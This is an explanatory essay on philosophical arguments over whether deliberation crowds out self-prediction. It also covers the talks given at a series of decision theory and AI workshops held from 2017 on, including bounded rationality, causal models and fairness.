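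Levi considered someone who prefers red wine to white and is offered a bet on her own order. If a ticket pays $1 when she orders red, she should pay any price below $1 for it, since she can guarantee a win by ordering red. Her fair betting rate is therefore 1. If credences are betting rates, she is certain that she will order red, and white is no longer a serious possibility for her. She then has only one option, which leaves nothing for a theory of rational choice to rule out. The same would happen whenever anyone preferred one option to another. Levi concluded that, to avoid this, she should have no credence about what she will order.

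Wlodek Rabinowicz, who spoke at the 2015 conference, examined these arguments in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002). He replied that a bet is a poor measure of a credence if offering the bet changes the credence. If no bet is offered, the diner will probably order red, but a big enough prize for ordering white will probably make her order white. Hájek has a similar example. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if someone promised him a million dollars for doing so, he would lie awake worrying. His confidence before the offer was real, although a bet could not have measured it.

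This seems to be a good reply, and Levi conceded more than his slogan suggests. He explained in 2007 that he had always meant the argument to depend on treating credences as betting rates. An agent could coherently have another kind of credence about her own acts, but it would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in her deliberation. This view makes prediction useless during deliberation, which is a much weaker claim than that deliberation leaves no room for it.

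Another argument for Levi's conclusion does not involve bets. Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, credits a precise version to the philosopher Frederic Schick. If an agent knows her options, her preferences and the rule by which she chooses, she can work out what she will choose, and then she has no choice left to make. Hájek answers that she may be sure she will choose rationally without yet knowing which option is rational, and that she deliberates to find out. A perfectly rational agent, who saw every consequence of her beliefs at once, would have nothing to deliberate about, but that does not show that deliberation prevents an agent from assigning probabilities to her own choice.

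### Hájek's objections

Hájek, who thanks Price and the conference audience, objected to the thesis itself as well as to the arguments for it. One objection concerns how credences change. At noon, before she has begun to think about dinner, the diner is 50% confident that she will have red wine. At seven she starts deliberating and, according to DCOP, the credence vanishes. It returns, at or near certainty, once she has decided. On the standard Bayesian account, people should revise their credences only by conditioning on new evidence. But DCOP implies that starting to deliberate removes a credence even when it brings no new evidence.

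The example also violates van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, under which her credence at noon should match the one she expects to have later. She knows at noon that she will be deliberating at seven. If DCOP is true, she should expect to have no credence about the wine then, so her 50% credence at noon has no later credence to match.

Hájek next imagines having a detailed file on someone's tastes, habits and options, and forming a credence about what this person will choose. He then discovers that he is that person. It would be odd if his credence disappeared at that moment, since he has just gained information. The problem is worse if he has files on two people and knows only that he is one of them. If he assigned a credence to each person's choice, he would be assigning one to his own, so DCOP seems to stop him from predicting what either of them will do.

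An agent that cannot assign a probability to its own choice also cannot assign one to some other propositions. Suppose that Hájek is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. His credence that she will worry must then equal his credence that he will go to Iraq. If he can have no credence about going, he can have none about whether she will worry. Nor can he assign a probability to the choice of a twin who he believes will choose exactly as he does. The twin is much like the identical program in MIRI's version of the prisoner's dilemma. Under DCOP, an agent that knew it was playing against its copy could not assign a probability to the copy's move while choosing its own.

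Perhaps the hardest of Hájek's examples to dismiss involves no numbers. While deliberating, the diner can surely judge that she is more likely to order red wine than red wine followed by port, and more likely to do either than to drink a shot of petrol.

Hájek also argues that some decision theories need the credences that DCOP forbids. Egan's case of Paul and the button is an example. Suppose that Paul values killing all psychopaths at 10 and his own death at −100. Suppose also, for simplicity, that all psychopaths would press the button and nobody else would. Then his credence that he is a psychopath equals x, his credence that he will press. Under CDT, pressing is worth 10 − 100x and not pressing is worth 0, so CDT cannot rank the two options without x. If x is 0.05, pressing is worth 5, so Paul becomes more confident that he will press. If x rises to 0.2, pressing is worth −10 and his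 confidence falls. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process of this kind, in which the agent keeps adjusting her credences about her options until they settle. In Paul's case, x settles at 0.1.

Levi drew the opposite conclusion and blamed the theories. He even denied that Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem. In the version he discusses, the agent knows how likely people are to do what the predictor has forecast. To work out how likely each forecast is given her choice, she also needs a credence about the forecast, and together these imply a credence about her choice. Describing the predictor differently avoids this. If the agent knows directly that the forecast is 90% likely to be right whichever way she chooses, she has the conditional probabilities she needs without any probability for the choice. This requires treating conditional probability as basic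 instead of defining it as a ratio, but Price, Hájek and Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who pioneered the theory of credence in the 1920s, all favoured doing that anyway.

Evidential decision theory uses only conditional probabilities of this kind, so an evidentialist can accept DCOP and still calculate expected utilities. A causalist who accepts it has difficulty with cases like Paul's. Accepting DCOP was therefore much less of a problem for Price than it would have been for Joyce.

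### Liu and Price's reply

Price had defended DCOP partly by saying that a deliberating agent has no evidence about what she will choose. Hájek thought the diner should be better able than anyone to predict her order, because she knows at least as much about her past orders as the waiter does and can also feel a slight inclination towards the red. Hájek reports that Price, in his May 2015 talk, suggested as a compromise that a deliberating agent may have credences about her choice, but "muted" ones that do not guide her decision. Hájek welcomed this as a retreat, and asked what makes something a credence if it does not play a credence's usual role.

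The full reply came in *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price 2019), whose title plays on DARC, Hájek's name for the thesis that "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences". The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded the work, as well as the CSER project behind the workshops. Liu and Price first tried to show that gaps in an agent's credences are nothing to worry about. Their example is a detective called Marple, who was 75% confident that the butler did it until she found new evidence at lunch. Now she is pacing the garden, working out what the evidence means. It would be misleading to report that she is 75% confident, but she has not yet reached a new figure. Liu and Price compare her to an airport arrivals board whose flaps are still spinning.

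Marple's gap has most of the features that Hájek complained about. Her credence disappears when she starts to think and reappears when she stops. If she had known before lunch that she would spend the afternoon thinking, a literal reading of the Reflection Principle would have left her without a credence that morning too. If she thinks that the butler will probably kill again if he is guilty, her credence that there will be another murder is also suspended. If she suddenly realises that the butler is a man she once saw in a hat shop, her view of that man is suspended too. Liu and Price say that any realistic reasoner has such gaps, since nobody can update instantly.

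The comparison shows that a gap need not be a disaster. But Marple has new evidence to process and the diner may have none, a difference that Liu and Price acknowledge. Marple's gap would also disappear if she could think fast enough, so it gives no reason to expect a gap in the ideal agents that decision theorists usually have in mind. She may even have a credence while she is in the garden, since she can still judge that the butler is more likely to have done it than the butler and the cook together. The diner makes the same sort of judgment about port and petrol.

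Liu and Price also point out that whether an agent can deliberate and predict at once depends on how it works. They imagine a simple machine that tosses an internal coin to decide whether to move left or right. While the coin is in the air, the machine can consider the evidence about the coin and be 50% confident that it will go left. Another machine has no coin, so it unplugs its own processor and tosses that instead. It cannot consider evidence until another part of it plugs the processor back in. People might resemble either machine, and if they resemble the second, DCOP is true of them only because of how they happen to be built.

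Liu and Price wanted something stronger than this, and they found it in the work of the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believed yesterday that it would rain, you search your memory, but if they ask whether you believe it is raining now, you look out of the window. Philosophers call this second case "transparency", because you look through the question about your belief to what the belief is about. Moran thinks the same is true of action. When the diner asks herself "What will I order?", she answers by asking "What should I order?", and she thinks about the food and the wine, not about what she has ordered before.

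You can know what you will do by inferring it from evidence, as the waiter does, or by making up your mind. Liu and Price argue that you can't use the waiter's method while you are deliberating. In their example, the owner of a bed and breakfast asks a guest whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. He can answer the first question with a decision and the second with a forecast. But if she asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast today, she has in effect asked the same question twice. This also explains why the agent can lack a credence that the waiter has, even though the agent has more information. The agent will know what she is ordering because she has decided, so she doesn't know until she decides.

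Transparency is a much better argument than the arrivals board, because it picks out something special about one's own present choice. But it establishes something narrower than DCOP. Suppose the guest has ordered toast on 29 of the last 30 mornings. He does not forget this when he starts to think about breakfast. He should not decide by consulting the figure, but that doesn't mean he has no opinion about how likely he is to order toast. Hájek had already pointed out that one can have a credence without attending to it. Liu and Price reply that a stored credence that no longer functions as it normally would isn't a credence in the sense they mean. They are entitled to use the word that way, but then they and Hájek may agree about the guest's state of mind.

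Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, concede that the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction (DCOP) fails for some agents. They describe a man whose phone predicts his choices from his shopping, restaurant bookings and Facebook likes. If the man and his phone together count as one agent, that agent has a credence about its choice while it is choosing. Liu and Price accept this, but doubt that the phone is part of the agent in the sense that matters, because it bears no responsibility for the decision. Similarly, a phone might guess the result of a challenged line call in tennis while the electronic system is still checking it, but the guess would not count as a ruling.

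This answer is natural enough for a man and his phone, but it is less helpful for a computer program, where the part that predicts and the part that decides may share code and memory. Which part is "the agent" then depends on which makes the final decision. All that remains of DCOP is the advice that this part should not use a forecast of its output in place of working the output out. That is sensible, but it gives a designer no reason to leave out the forecasting part or to think that a program containing it would be incoherent.

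A difficulty arises if the part of the agent that makes the decision can see the forecast. The blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a machine that is 99% accurate at predicting people who have not seen its predictions. Bob likes to rebel, so if he sees that the machine gives an act a probability of 50% or more, he doesn't do it, and if the probability is below 50%, he does. No probability the machine shows him will be accurate. The post compares this to the halting problem, the problem of telling, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, which no program can solve. Most agents are not as contrary as Bob, and his case only limits how accurate a forecast can be. It doesn't show that a deliberating agent can't have a forecast of its own choice.

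### How much of the dispute is about words?

Joyce presented himself as an opponent of DCOP, and in a 2002 paper he argued that deliberation requires prediction. In his model, the diner's confidence in "I will decide on red" rises and falls with how good red looks to her, and she has decided when she becomes certain. Joyce defends believing something because one likes the idea of it, which would normally be wishful thinking, on the grounds that these beliefs make themselves true. If being certain that she will choose red leads her to choose it, she has all the evidence she needs as soon as she is certain. In 2007 he added that a free agent, while deliberating, may ignore any other evidence about what she is likely to do.

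Liu and Price think Joyce's view amounts to DCOP, the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction. They compare Joyce with Ramsey, who defined a credence by the bets a person would accept. Ramsey thought that a deliberating agent is not trying to discover whether she will act, because that is up to her. He therefore counted her growing inclination to order red as an intention, while Joyce counts it as a belief. But neither thinks she should form it by studying evidence about her habits. When Levi denied that she can "predict" her choice, he meant predicting it from such evidence. On this reading, Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about which mental states to call beliefs.

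This is persuasive as an account of Joyce and Levi, up to a point. Joyce said that the agent *need not* follow the evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price think this is too weak, because once she is deliberating she can no longer treat the matter as a question of evidence. The disagreement is substantive, since Joyce's claim would still allow her to use the evidence. They thank Joyce for comments on an early version, but this does not show that he accepted their reading.

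The reading also seems unlikely to extend to Hájek, who thinks, contrary to Liu and Price, that the diner can have a credence based on ordinary evidence, such as her past orders, while she is deliberating. Liu and Price may also be wrong on another point, as may Joyce, who wrote that it is always fallacious to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". Someone who enjoys surprising people, as Bob does, has a good reason to care about what he is likely to do. Liu and Price consider a similar case, in which a person does something to prove her own prediction right. They reply that her reason is then her memory of having made the prediction, not the credence itself, which preserves the principle but relies on a very fine distinction.

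### Later replies and a middle position

Katia Vavova also replied to Hájek's paper, and thought that his wine examples were too easy. In *Deliberation and prediction*, she considers someone thinking of running a marathon who has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. Another runner always keeps hers, but she has to win a place through a lottery and has a 30% chance of getting one. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the runner with the poor record would be wrong to think of her own failure as something that might happen to her, like losing the lottery, since it is up to her whether she trains.

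Vavova concludes that deliberation makes prediction harder but not impossible. The runner needs the 30% figure to see that the plan is hard and that she should get help. Vavova is less sure what the runner's credence should be. It might be higher than 30%, because statistics do not determine what a free agent does, or it might stay at 30% but with less confidence in the estimate. The higher credence looks risky, because if the record really is a good guide, a bookmaker could make money from runners who thought this way.

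Since 2019 philosophers have asked more about how people may use predictions of their own conduct. Stephen White's *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) finds no good argument for a blanket ban on using them. In one of White's examples, Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets, reasons that since he will probably betray his friend's secret sooner or later, he may as well do it now and enjoy the attention. White thinks Pierre may use the prediction to limit the damage, for instance by telling the secret now if he would otherwise tell it when it would hurt his friend more. But he may not use his own weakness as an excuse to get something he would otherwise have to give up. DCOP was never about cases like this, because Levi and Price both allowed predictions of one's later choices.

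Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision*, a draft from April 2026, addresses the choice a person is making now. Hieronymi imagines paying neuroscientists to use a chip in her brain to make her decide to go for a walk at 7:30 every morning. One cold morning, shortly before 7:30, she decides to stay on the sofa, though she is still confident that the scientists will change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks "eh, fine" and goes. She still had to make the decision herself, but she did not have to ignore her prediction to do so. In a more realistic case, a close friend tells her that she will end up adopting a child. She believes her friend, although she has not yet decided and does not yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to. As she comes to see them, she becomes even more confident that her friend was right.

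If Hieronymi is right, deciding and predicting answer different questions, and neither answer can replace the other, but a person can have both at once. This is a serious problem for the argument from transparency, which requires deliberation to exclude the prediction. Liu and Price could say that the friend is like the phone, an outside source that makes its own forecast. But Hieronymi believes what her friend tells her, so the prediction is now one of her own beliefs.

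Ratoff (2024) gives new support to Joyce's approach by defending the view that intentions are beliefs about what one will do. If that view is right, practical reasoning is a special kind of reasoning about facts.

Herrmann's reply, a dissertation at the University of California, Irvine, with Joyce and Skyrms on the committee, is the closest to MIRI's interests. It is partly motivated by the problem of embedded agency, raised by AI researchers, which is how an agent can reason about a world that contains the agent itself. Herrmann wants the agent's model of the world to include all of the agent's own reasoning and nothing the agent is certain is false. Supporters of DCOP fail the first requirement because they leave the agent's acts out of the model. Herrmann thinks Hájek and Joyce fail the second because both say that a diner who is certain she will order red could still order white, a possibility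 her own beliefs exclude.

Herrmann proposes instead that an agent controls her options to the extent that their probabilities follow their desirability as she learns more. Suppose the diner doesn't know tonight's special yet. She thinks it is 60% likely to be steak, which would go better with red wine, and 40% likely to be fish, which would go better with white. She is therefore 60% confident that she will order red. When the waiter tells her the special is fish, white becomes the better choice and her credence that she will order red drops to zero. She has had a credence about her order throughout, and her order still depends on her reasons.

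The drawback of this account is that the agent never has a moment at which she could choose otherwise. Once she has taken in everything relevant, she is certain what she will do, and Herrmann thinks Levi was right about this. People who believe that freedom requires such a moment will find the account inadequate. The drawback matters less for a deterministic program of the sort Soares discussed in 2015, because it never had such a moment.

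## Who took part in the meetings from 2017 on, and what did they discuss?

Liu and Price presented *Heart of DARCness*, their reply to Hájek, at a workshop on AI, decision theory and "severe uncertainty" at Trinity College, Cambridge, on 17 March, probably in 2017. Severe uncertainty is, roughly, uncertainty that an agent cannot reduce to reliable probabilities. CSER's *Artificial Intelligence, Decision Theory, and Severe Uncertainty (Workshop)* lists four other speakers. Ahmed's talk was called "Rationality and Future Discounting", which suggests that it was about how much weight to give later benefits rather than about Newcomb's problem. Richard Bradley of the London School of Economics (LSE) spoke on "Deciding with Confidence", and Catrin Campbell-Moore of Bristol spoke on "Risk Avoidance Can't be Accurate". Bernhard Salow of Cambridge had not announced a title. CSER and Cambridge's School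 of Arts and Humanities funded the workshop.

CSER's notice of the workshop gives no year, but other records suggest 2017. LSE's *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* lists Salow at Cambridge in October 2016, presenting joint work with Campbell-Moore. Oxford Talks' *Catrin Campbell-Moore* lists Campbell-Moore at Bristol by January 2017. The workshop is missing from CSER's list of events from May 2017 to July 2018, which makes March 2018 less likely.

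Salow and Campbell-Moore's joint work was about the philosopher Lara Buchak's decision theory, which lets rational agents avoid risk more than expected utility theory does. Buchak had shown that such agents must sometimes avoid evidence to get what they want. Salow and Campbell-Moore argued that, if the theory is right, agents must sometimes avoid evidence even when they are only trying to form good beliefs.

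Free evidence can look harmful to a cautious agent. Suppose a bet wins 4 or loses 10, and she squares her chance of winning when she values it. At a 70% chance the bet is worth −10 + 0.49 × 14 = −3.14 to her, so she declines. A free test is equally likely to raise the chance to 90% or lower it to 50%. After a good result the bet would be worth −10 + 0.81 × 14 = 1.34, and she would take it. But before the test, the plan "bet if the result is good" gives her a 5% chance of losing 10, a 50% chance of nothing and a 45% chance of winning 4. She squares the 95% chance of not losing and the 45% chance of winning, so the plan is worth −10 + 0.9025 × 10 + 0.2025 × 4 = −0.165. That is less than the 0 she gets by not betting, so she would rather not see the result. An agent who maximises expected utility never has this reason to refuse free information.

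### Who organised, paid and attended

The series proper began with a workshop in July 2017. According to DECISION-AI, its organisers wanted it to do "community building and road-mapping" and to identify research programmes that decision theory and AI could share. ISPR's call for participation, *Workshop on Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), offered free places while seats lasted, and they ran out. It lists CSER, CFI, MCMP and the Cambridge philosophy faculty as sponsors. CSER also credits the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the Hauser-Raspe Foundation.

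| Meeting | Organisers | Named funders and sponsors | Ahmed on the programme? | MIRI staff on the programme? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity College, 17 March (probably 2017) | Not named | CSER, School of Arts and Humanities | Yes | No |
| Trinity College, 28–31 July 2017 | Liu, Price, Hartmann | Two foundations, CSER, CFI, MCMP, philosophy faculty | No | No |
| Munich, 27–28 July 2018 | Stern, Hartmann, Liu, Price | Cambridge-LMU Strategic Partnership (for the series) | No | No |
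| Canberra, 26–27 August 2019 | Seth Lazar, Hájek, Hartmann, Liu, Price | CFI; Humanising Machine Intelligence, a project at the Australian National University (ANU) | No | No |
| Beijing, 13–15 August 2020 | Cancelled | | | |

People who are not listed on a workshop's programme may still have attended. The July 2017 workshop was open to anyone who registered in time, so Ahmed, who worked at the host university, could have gone. University of Tübingen's *At the "DECISION-AI II" in München* (2018) reports that Dilectiss Liu, who is not on the Munich programme, went to that meeting and talked with academics and people from industry about machine learning. Someone from MIRI could also have attended without being listed. This is less likely to have happened in Canberra, where the organisers restricted attendance, as CSER's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence III (Invite only)*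 shows.

Ten people spoke in July 2017, after Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh opened the meeting. Two of them, Halpern and Stern, had also been at Newnham in 2015. Pedro Ortega of Google DeepMind was the only speaker from an AI company. Two talks were close to MIRI's concerns. R.A. Briggs of Stanford argued that real-life Newcomb problems are rare, and Ramana Kumar, an Australian computer scientist, argued that choosing a decision procedure for a machine is a separate project. Most of the other talks were about causal models or the resources that reasoning takes.

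### Decisions that cost something to make

At Newnham, Slepnev had asked for the correct decision, whatever resources it took to find. Halpern, Ortega and Thomas Icard of Stanford all assumed instead that an agent has limited time, memory or computing power, and that a theory of rational choice should take these limits into account. Philosophers and computer scientists call this subject bounded rationality.

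Halpern, whose talk drew on joint work with Rafael Pass and Lior Seeman, described two ways of doing it. In the first, which goes back to the economist Ariel Rubinstein, the agent chooses among programs instead of acts. Formally, the programs are Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each program's score is the value of what it achieves minus a penalty for its complexity, such as its running time. In his abstract, Halpern uses this approach to explain why people who give too much weight to the evidence they hear first may be making "quite rational decisions".

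A simpler case makes the claim plausible. Suppose an agent must pick one of two answers that look equally likely. A right answer earns 10 points, reading a clue loses 1, and each clue favors the right answer 80% of the time. The first clue raises her chance of being right from 50% to 80%, which is worth 3 points, so she reads it. Two more clues would raise her chance to 89.6%, but that is worth only 0.96 points, less than she would lose by reading even one of them. Longer runs of clues are even less worthwhile, so she stops, and the first clue decides her answer. Someone who starts out 80% confident has no reason to read any clues. If two people start out 80% confident of opposite answers, neither reads the evidence that might have brought them to agree. In Halpern's model, two people can reach opposite conclusions even after hearing the same evidence.

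Penalizing programs for the computation they use is difficult because somebody has to find the best program, and that search also uses computation. If the agent does the search, she has to decide how long to spend on it, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on. A designer can spare a machine this regress by choosing its program in advance, but the designer then faces the same problem.

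Halpern's second approach, which originated with the game theorist Abraham Neyman, treats computation as free but limited. Halpern modelled people as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. An automaton with five states could record how many clues an answer was ahead or behind, but only up to two. Halpern and colleagues proved that their simple algorithm for such machines performs optimally as the number of states increases. It also behaved in some of the ways that people do in experiments.

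Ortega's theory measures the cost of a decision by how far it moves the agent from a default. Let q(x) be the probability that the agent would pick option x without thinking, p(x) the probability that it picks x after thinking, and U(x) the utility of x. In its standard form, the rule is to choose the probabilities p that maximise

Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)]

The first sum is expected utility. The second is zero if the agent keeps to its default, q, and grows as p moves away from q. The number β, which researchers in Ortega's field call the inverse temperature, is high when thinking takes few resources. The whole expression has the form of a free energy in physics. The best p(x) is proportional to q(x)e^(βU(x)).

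Take two options worth 1 and 0, and a default that picks each half the time. If p is the probability of picking the better one, the agent maximises

p − (1/β)[p ln 2p + (1 − p) ln 2(1 − p)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives ln[p/(1 − p)] = β, so p = e^β/(1 + e^β). This is about 73% when β is 1 and about 99% when β is 5.

| Inverse temperature | Policy | Expected utility | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
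| 1 | Keep to the default | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | Pick the better option 73% of the time | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| 1 | Always pick the better option | 1 | 0.693 | 0.307 |
| 5 | Keep to the default | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 5 | Pick the better option 99% of the time | 0.993 | 0.131 | 0.863 |
| 5 | Always pick the better option | 1 | 0.139 | 0.861 |

A simple way to carry out the rule helps explain why an agent would spend effort looking for the better option and still sometimes pick the worse one. The agent draws an option at random from its default. It always keeps the better option, but keeps the worse one only with probability e^(−β) and otherwise draws again. This produces exactly the 73% and 99% above, after an average of 1.46 and 1.99 draws. If only one of a million options is any good, a demanding agent would need about a million draws, while a less demanding one would settle for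 something worse and stop much sooner.

The theory also implies that very different agents can behave identically. An agent that picks one of two options 73% of the time may have a default that favours neither option, a utility difference of 1 and a β of 1. It could also have the same default with a utility difference of 0.2 and a β of 5, or no preference and a default of picking that option 73% of the time. So someone who observes only the choices of a machine or a person cannot tell whether they reflect a preference or a habit.

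Ortega extended the rule to sequences of decisions, and two familiar planning methods turned out to be special cases. Expectimax assumes that the world acts at random, while minimax, a standard method for games like chess, assumes an opponent who always makes the worst move for the agent. Both follow from giving the world its own inverse temperature, β. If the agent can receive 1 or 0 with equal probability, a β near zero gives the situation a value of 0.5, the average, and a very negative β gives it a value of 0, the worst case. A β of −1 gives 0.38, which suits an agent that partly distrusts its surroundings.

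All of this depends on the cost term, an assumption about how much effort thinking takes. It fits an agent that searches by drawing samples, but fits less well if the options are already sorted, because the agent can find the best one with almost no effort, however unlikely that option was by default.

Icard's talk was about whether one principle, or a few, could cover all the uses of randomness in artificial agents. In ordinary decision theory, tossing a coin between two options is never better than taking the better one. If they are worth 10 and 6, the toss is worth 8. Yet engineers use randomness almost everywhere in artificial agents. A coin helps Slepnev's forgetful driver from 2015 by making up for a lack of memory, and a driver with a working memory would not need it. Random draws reduce the amount of searching Ortega's agent has to do.

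### Causal models

Under both causal decision theory (CDT) and functional decision theory (FDT), an agent works out what would follow from changing one variable in a causal graph. Three speakers in July 2017 examined such graphs. Frederick Eberhardt of the California Institute of Technology asked which variables may appear in one. A purely probabilistic model can include variables that are functions of each other, but such variables create problems in a causal model. Total cholesterol, for example, includes LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which does not. Setting total cholesterol to 200 therefore has no definite effect on the heart unless we specify which kind to change, and nobody can change the total while holding all its parts fixed.

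Eberhardt's point seems to bear on MIRI's graphs too, though his abstract does not mention them. Soares and Fallenstein had complained that nobody could say where in a graph an agent's action is. If a graph includes both a program's output and the states of the transistors that compute it, the two are not separate things that one can change independently.

Stern's talk, "Why Think That Causes Must Precede Their Effects", became a paper in the *Synthese* special issue. On the interventionist account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward developed, X is a cause of Y if some way of intervening on X would change Y. This definition doesn't mention time. *Decision Theory and the Future of AI* (Liu, Hartmann and Price 2021) includes Stern's conclusion that the common-sense assumption that causes come before their effects is nonetheless very useful. Under that assumption, one can work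 out whether X is causally relevant to Y from probabilities and dates, without considering interventions.

For example, air pressure, barometer readings and storms are all correlated, but once one knows the pressure, the reading doesn't help predict the storm. This would be true if the pressure caused both, but also if the needle moved the pressure and the pressure then caused the storm. An interventionist separates the two explanations by imagining someone pushing the needle. If the pressure fell before the needle moved, one can rule out the second explanation without imagining anything. The method still requires data on common causes, because without data on the pressure, the barometer would look like a cause of storms. In the talk, Stern added that knowing when events happened isn't enough to work out how much of Y a given X explains, which does require hypothetical interventions.

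Stern thought the assumption especially powerful for deciding whether "dominance reasoning" applies. Causalists use this reasoning to argue that taking both boxes is better than taking one, whatever the opaque box holds. For a causalist, the argument is sound only if the choice does not affect what is in the box. If causes precede their effects and the predictor filled the box yesterday, the choice cannot affect what is in it, and the causalist needs no further calculation.

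That is a neat shortcut for someone who already accepts CDT, but it will not persuade many of CDT's opponents. In 2011 Price proposed that causal dependence is evidential dependence as a deciding agent sees it, so he would presumably reject the assumption in the strongest versions of Newcomb's problem. Slepnev's agents reason with sentences of arithmetic, which have no dates.

Jiji Zhang of Lingnan University in Hong Kong asked whether the numbers in a causal graph could be an agent's own credences. A causal Bayesian network combines a graph with probabilities of the form "Y, if someone set X to x". On a subjective reading, the graph is the causal structure the agent believes in, and the probabilities are her credences on the supposition that X is x. These credences don't require a probability for X itself, so a deliberating agent could have them even if Levi was right that she has no credence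 about her own act.

The subjective reading had a known difficulty. In the *Synthese* paper that followed, Zhang, Teddy Seidenfeld and Hailin Liu proposed to address it by letting these credences be indeterminate, so that the agent has a set of probabilities instead of one. Zhang had argued in the talk that such a set should usually be non-convex, meaning it can contain two probability assignments without containing all mixtures of them.

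One reason to want this is that averaging hypotheses can make independent events look dependent. Suppose an agent believes that two machines run independently, and that either each fails 20% of the time or each fails 80% of the time. They fail together 4% of the time under the first hypothesis and 64% under the second. Averaging the hypotheses gives each machine a 50% chance of failing and gives a 34% chance that both fail. Independent machines that each fail half the time would fail together only 25% of the time, so the average doesn't fit the agent's causal graph, even though each hypothesis does.

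When an agent's set of probabilities is not convex, her preferences between pairs of options may not reveal which options she would accept from a larger menu. Suppose her set puts the chance that the first machine fails at either 20% or 80%. Option A pays 1 if it fails, B pays 1 if it doesn't, and C pays 0.55 for certain. Under a rule that Levi favoured, an option is acceptable if at least one probability in the set makes it the best. If she chooses between A and C, C is acceptable because A is worth only 0.2 when the chance of failure is 20%. If she chooses between B and C, C is acceptable because B is worth only 0.2 when the chance is 80%. But if all three are available, B is best at 20% and A is best at 80%, so she must reject C. Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu therefore used choice functions, which specify the acceptable options in every menu, and they extended an earlier theory of Seidenfeld's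 to cases where the probability of an outcome depends on the act.

### What someone has to supply from outside

David Danks, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, discussed how decision theory and most AI both rely on someone outside the system to specify what it should value, what actions it can take, and whether it is fit to handle the situation. The first few lines of Newcomb's problem specify all of this, so philosophers arguing about the problem rarely notice how much they have been given.

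Suppose a program advises on parole, and releasing someone who reoffends is four times as bad as detaining someone who would not have. If p is the probability of reoffending, the expected harm is 4p for release and 1 − p for detention, so the program should recommend release when p is below 20%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Someone has to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other before decision theory can give a threshold. Decision theory also doesn't show that the program left out an option, such as release with supervision, or that a model built from adult records is unsuitable for teenagers.

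Danks saw a conflict between making a system autonomous and making it beneficial. A more autonomous system needs people to specify less about its values, actions and contexts, but a system is beneficial only if these are right *for us*. He explored ways to reduce what people must specify, and how each would affect the system's users. The conflict seems real, and a better choice between CDT and EDT would not resolve it, since both theories take the utilities and the options as given.

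Ulrike Hahn, a psychologist at Birkbeck in London, asked whether decision theory is relevant to the future of AI at all. In the abstract, Hahn promised several arguments that it might not be, drawn from the psychology of human judgement and the history of computer models in cognitive science and AI, but did not spell them out. An argument from psychology might begin with the fact that people misjudge probabilities in experiments but still manage to cross roads, run businesses and bring up children. If they can do without expected utility, perhaps machines can too. An argument from the history of AI might be that engineers have built many successful systems, such as programs that recognise images, without consulting any theory of rational choice.

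The best reply is probably that people can use decision theory to judge a choice that was made some other way. Liu and colleagues took this view in their editorial, which treats decision theory as a source of standards for evaluating and improving decisions, including those that machine learning systems make. An engineer who wants to know whether a parole program is any good has to ask how bad its mistakes are and how often it makes them, however the program works inside. Halpern's talk suggests a reply to the psychological argument in particular, since behavior that looks irrational may be the best an agent can do with reasonable effort.

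Neither reply is complete. If modellers can set the penalty for computation freely, they can make almost any behaviour look optimal, so Halpern's approach needs independent evidence of how large that penalty is. A standard is also useful only where people agree on it. Expected utility gives an agreed answer in the parole case, but decision theorists disagree about the standard in Newcomb's problem, so Hahn's question remains open for the very cases that brought MIRI to Cambridge in 2015.

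### Fairness, ethics and machine learning

For the Munich workshop, the organisers wanted to connect decision theory with newer research programmes, including quantum information theory, social network analysis and causal inference. CSER announced seven invited speakers, and anyone else could submit a talk by 30 April 2018 through an open call on PhilEvents, *2nd Workshop on Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The final programme, published by CFI, lists eleven speakers. The four additional speakers, who probably came through the open call, were Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind, Johannes Treutlein of TU Berlin, Benjamin Eva of Konstanz and Zoe Cremer of ETH Zürich.

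Only Treutlein's title mentions Newcomblike problems. Everitt spoke on "Goal Alignment in Reinforcement Learning", or how to make a system that learns from rewards pursue what its designers want. Dominik Janzing's talk linked machine learning with physics, and Eva discussed when two causal structures are similar. Several other titles had little to do with the 2015 agenda. Tina Eliassi-Rad's title, "Just Machine Learning", was a pun on justice. Teresa Scantamburlo discussed "The Progress of Machine Decisions", and Christian List of the LSE spoke on how to represent moral judgements. Cremer spoke on how neuroscience and empirical ethics might help people keep control of AI.

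The meetings still took up older questions. Wolfgang Spohn, who had argued in 1977 that agents have no use for probabilities of their own acts, gave a talk called "From Nash to Dependency Equilibria". In a Nash equilibrium, each player's move is the best reply to the other's, which she treats as independent of her own. Spohn's alternative lets the players' moves depend on each other, and each player maximises her expected utility conditional on her own move. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who are certain to move alike may therefore both cooperate. MIRI wanted the same result for two copies of a program, but Spohn reached it through game theory, without using source code.

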